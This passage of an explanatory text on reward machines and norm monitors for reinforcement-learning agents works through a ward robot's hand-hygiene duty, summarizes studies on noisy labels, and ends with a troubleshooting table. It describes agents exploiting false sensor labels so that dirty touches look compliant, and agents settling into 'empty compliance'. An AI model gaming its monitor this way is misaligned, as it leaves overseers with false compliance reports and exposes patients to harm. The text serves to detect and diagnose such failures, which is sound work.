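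### One false label

The monitor, the penalties and the model checker all depend on the labels being correct. Suppose the dispenser is empty but its sensor reports *cleaned* whenever the robot presses the lever. The robot enters, and the ward automaton moves to "duty pending". The robot presses the lever, and the false label moves the automaton to "no duty pending". The automaton stays in that state when the robot then touches the patient with a dirty gripper. The robot loses no reward in training, and the monitor records a fulfilled duty in testing because it reads the same sensor.

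Errors in the other labels have different effects:

| Error | Effect on the ward automaton | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False *cleaned* | clears a duty that should be pending | dirty touch goes unseen |
| Missed *entered* | the duty never arises | dirty touch goes unseen |
| Missed *touched* | the violation does not register | dirty touch goes unseen |
| Missed *cleaned* | the duty stays pending | the robot cleans again, or incurs a penalty for a clean touch |
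| False *entered* | a duty arises without cause | the same |
| False *touched* | registers a violation if a duty is pending | penalty for nothing |

The first three errors hide violations, and the last three produce false ones. False violations usually get noticed because the robot wastes time or its violation count looks too high. Hidden violations make the results look better, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

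Training can also make a rare sensor error common. Suppose the sensor reports *cleaned* as soon as the robot arrives at the dispenser. Walking past without cleaning then earns more reward than stopping to clean, so the robot learns to do it every time. The monitor records full compliance even though every touch is dirty.

Even a rare labelling error makes the statistical bound wrong. If 1% of entries produce a false *cleaned*, a test of 1,000 duties contains about ten hidden violations, but the monitor detects none, so the designer calculates a bound of 0.3%. Finding these violations requires a check that does not use the robot's labels. In a simulator, a second monitor can read the true state, and any difference between the two monitors is due to label errors. On a real ward, a person could swab the gripper before a sample of touches that the monitor counts as clean. If 300 swabs are all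 clean, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of such touches are dirty.

Sometimes the error is in a definition instead of a sensor. In Neufeld's miniature Pac-Man, the norm was a duty to be benevolent, so the rules also had to state that eating a person is not benevolent, and then define what counts as eating the ghost. If one of these definitions is missing or incomplete, violations go undetected just as they would with a faulty sensor, and a physical check such as a swab will not reveal the problem.

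### Keeping track of doubt

Even an accurate sensor's reports of a rare event can often be wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grid with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. In 10,800 randomly chosen cells, it will on average detect 198 of the 200 coffee machines and raise 106 false alarms, so only about 65% of its reports of coffee are correct.

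Their agent keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine, updates all of them at every step, and feeds them to the policy network with the observation. Suppose the 65% applied to *cleaned* in the ward. After one report, the robot's probability that the duty is still pending would fall from 1 to 0.35. With a penalty weight of 5, the expected penalty for a touch would then be 1.74, so going to the bed at once would be worth 0.9 × 8.26 = 7.43. Cleaning again and getting a second report would lower the probability to 0.12 and be worth 7.61, so the robot would clean twice.

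But the second report adds evidence only if it is independent of the first. If the dispenser is empty, the second report repeats the same error. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their example, an agent that stays in one cell and gets the same report three times raises its probability of having found coffee from 65% to 88% and then 96%, without learning anything new. They say this had little practical effect in their experiments. It would matter more for a norm, because a robot could become confident that it had complied by repeatedly pressing an empty dispenser.

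Waiting can have the same effect. In the coffee example, a step without a report still leaves a probability of about 0.0002 that the event happened and the sensor missed it. If the ward robot applied that figure to *cleaned* at every step of a 480-step shift, its estimated probability of having cleaned would reach about 9% even though it had done nothing.

Prob-IRM is mainly a method for learning the reward machine itself. It samples ten plausible error-free versions of each noisy trace, weights them, and searches for a small machine that explains most of them. Prob-IRM searches again if the machine's predictions stop matching how episodes end. Parac and colleagues tested it on three delivery and visiting tasks in an office grid and three tasks of touching coloured balls in order. Reports from the noisy sensor were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. In most tests, only the sensor for the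 task's first event was noisy.

Prob-IRM performed about as well as a hand-written machine, except on the longest office task at 80%, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. An older learner that ignores noise did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. A recurrent network never solved the office tasks reliably. When the sequences were lengthened at 80%, Prob-IRM coped with three places, but its performance fell at four and dropped sharply at five.

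Another test shows why a fixed cut-off is risky. With sensors that were 80% accurate, treating every event above 70% probability as real worked well. A 90% cut-off rejected every report, so the agent learned nothing.

Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial noise with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. With these classifiers, agents fell short of the best behaviour even when they had the correct reward machine. The classifiers were worst at detecting decorations, which the agent must not step on. This rule was the closest thing to a norm in these tests. The classifiers' average F1 score, which falls with missed events and false alarms and is 1 at best, was 0.59 for decorations and 0.94 for coffee.

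All six are tasks. The method also assumes that the agent gets a correct signal of whether each run succeeded or failed. That is reasonable for a coffee delivery, because the recipient can tell whether the coffee arrived, but a patient can't tell whether a touch was clean.

### Doing without a labelling function

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the separate labelling function. Each transition of the machine instead has a condition on the raw observation, such as "x is at least 2 and below 3". In the ward, the transition that clears the duty could require the robot to be at the dispenser with a gripper wetness of at least 0.8.

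One of Krug and Neider's algorithms uses a reward machine supplied by the designer, and its tabular version converges under the same conditions as Q-learning. Another learns the machine. Whenever the environment's reward differs from the machine's prediction, the algorithm adds the run to a list of counterexamples and uses a constraint solver to find the machine with the fewest states that fits the whole list. The designer can supply the possible conditions or only their form, such as an interval for each coordinate. Krug and Neider report that their methods beat ordinary reinforcement learning and match existing reward-machine methods.

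The method is presented for tasks, with a running example of a robot that visits two offices in order and returns. For norms, it lets an auditor read the condition "wetness at least 0.8" and question the number. But a faulty wetness sensor would still mark the duty as fulfilled. The conditions can also miss breaches of norms about actions, as labels on states alone can. Learning the machine from rewards helps little with norms, because the rewards include a penalty for a dirty touch only if something already detects dirty touches.

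Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, keep the labels but let a network learn them. The designer supplies the machine, and a table of zeros and ones for each label encodes its transitions. The current state is a row of probabilities. With the ward states in the order "no duty pending", "duty pending", "violated", and a 65% probability of *cleaned*, one step gives

(0, 1, 0) → 0.65 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.35 · (0, 1, 0) = (0.65, 0.35, 0)

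Calculating the predicted reward takes only multiplication and addition, so training can trace an error in it back to the network that reads the labels and adjust that network. The agent cannot recognize a pickaxe or a lava field at first, and learns to do so from the rewards.

Umili and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, giving the agent's position as either coordinates or an image, and ran every setting ten times. Some tasks required the agent to visit items, in a set order or in any order, and others added items to avoid for the whole run. With frequent rewards, the agents performed nearly as well as those given the true labels and better than a recurrent network without a reward machine.

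When rewards came only at the end of an episode, agents on the avoidance tasks settled at a total reward of 0, on a scale from −100 to 100. They learned to avoid the forbidden items but never reached the goal, another case of empty compliance. Agents given true labels did the same, so the cause was the rare reward rather than the labels.

The network can also learn a wrong meaning that predicts the rewards equally well. For example, if every visit to the dispenser during training includes a cleaning, the network can learn "at the dispenser" instead of "cleaned". Umili and colleagues also warn that counterfactual experience may harm learning while the labels are unreliable, since one wrong label enters the replayed steps for every machine state.

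A different experiment of theirs, in which no agent acts, comes closest to norms. It used rule patterns from Declare, a language for constraints on business processes. The network received sequences of handwritten digits, each representing an event, and had to decide whether the sequence obeyed the rule, as a monitor does. It trained on sequences of up to five images and had the highest average accuracy of six methods on sequences of 10 and 15. The averages cover only the best seven of ten runs for each rule, chosen by training accuracy, so they somewhat overstate every method's accuracy.

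The network's F1 score for recognising longer activities in surveillance videos of people meeting and walking together was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the best purely neural method. DeepDFA has therefore been tested as a monitor on norm-like rules, but its use in training agents has been tested only on tasks.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
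| Few violations, and far fewer triggers than without norms | empty compliance | task reward, and what the agent does instead |
| Many duties still open at the end | the agent waits instead of acting | run longer episodes and count how often the deadline arrives |
| An exception applies more often than without norms | the agent brings it about, or its refund exceeds the penalty | count exceptions by who caused them, and add up overlapping refunds |
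| No violations with or without norms | the test never tempts the agent, or a label never occurs | count every label, and start episodes in tempting states |
| The monitor reports none, but an inspection finds some | a false label clears the duty | compare the labels with the simulator's true state or a manual sample |
| Violations after correct behaviour | a missed label, or a trigger that holds throughout the visit | step through one trace by hand |
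| Violations in spite of a high penalty | the agent does not see the automaton state, or discounting shrinks a late penalty | inspect the agent's inputs, and calculate the penalty's value at the moment of choice |
| Violations only in rare situations | too little training there, or a penalty that is too small from that state | list violations by starting state, and start more training episodes there |
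| Results differ widely between training runs | unstable learning | train and test at least 20 policies |
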